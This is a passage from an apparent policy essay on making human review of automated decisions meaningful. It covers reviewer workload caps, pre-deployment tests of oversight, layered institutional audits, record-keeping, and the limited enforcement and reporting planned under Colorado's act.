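Colorado's definition covers training and authority but not workload, and even a trained reviewer with full authority can't check a file in 50 seconds. Lawmakers could cap the number of cases a reviewer handles each day, just as they limit how long a lorry driver may drive without a rest. At 15 minutes a case, a reviewer could handle 28 in a seven-hour day. A fixed cap would be crude, since some cases take two minutes and others a whole morning, but an inspector could at least check whether it was followed.

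Ben Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review that case before approving the system. For example, a benefits department could give its caseworkers 500 old files with machine recommendations, including 50 recommendations based on summaries that each omit an important fact. If the caseworkers noticed only five of the omissions, the department would have to improve the oversight or abandon the plan.

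This would work even for waivers, up to a point. A tester can tell whether a caseworker noticed that the summary left out the mother's phone call, even though nobody can mark his final decision about her as simply right or wrong. The test would cost money and delay useful software. An agency would also have to repeat it when the supplier changed the model, because caseworkers who could spot the old version's mistakes might miss the new one's.

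Reviewing the whole institution can reveal errors that no reviewer of single cases would see. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers of oversight. One person checks outputs as they appear, others look for patterns and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the law and the organisation's contracts. At the warehouse, the manager sees only one slow packer, but an analyst looking at the year's figures might see that the software recommended dismissing 9% of the packers who trained new staff and 2% of the rest. She could ask for training hours to be removed from the calculation, which would protect every trainer after that.

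The packer who has already lost her job still needs someone to reopen her case. An institution's own reviewers may also be reluctant to find fault with a system that saves it money, so someone outside has to be able to check their work, which requires records. Knight writes that most health plans can show that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation that person saw. Without those records, an auditor can't later tell whether a reviewer missed something or was never shown it.

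### What enforcement records will show

Of the four new rules, only Arizona's was in force by November 2026, so there is hardly any record of enforcement yet. The GDPR has a longer history, and the ruling against Uber shows that a court can check whether a claim of human involvement is true. But four drivers had to sue to get that ruling, and most people who lose out from an automated decision never sue.

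Colorado's plans suggest light enforcement at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of one employee. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise is too vague to rely on and wants at least a year's delay, a grace period or staged deadlines.

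The attorney general must report on enforcement each year from January 2028, but that duty expires on 1 January 2030, so the act guarantees only two reports. The reports will give the number of cases filed and completed, the number of chances companies were given to correct a violation, and the number of companies that failed to use them. They need not include how many people asked for a human review, how many received one, how long the reviewers took or how often they changed the decision.

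Companies may have to keep much of that information anyway. Under the August draft, they would have to record who carried out each review, when, with what evidence, and whether and why the reviewer overrode the software. If the attorney general collected those records from a sample of companies, researchers could compare a firm whose reviewers took four minutes and changed 1% of decisions with a similar firm whose reviewers took 40 minutes and changed 12%. Independent experts could then re-examine some of the cases to find out which firm's reviewers were right more often.
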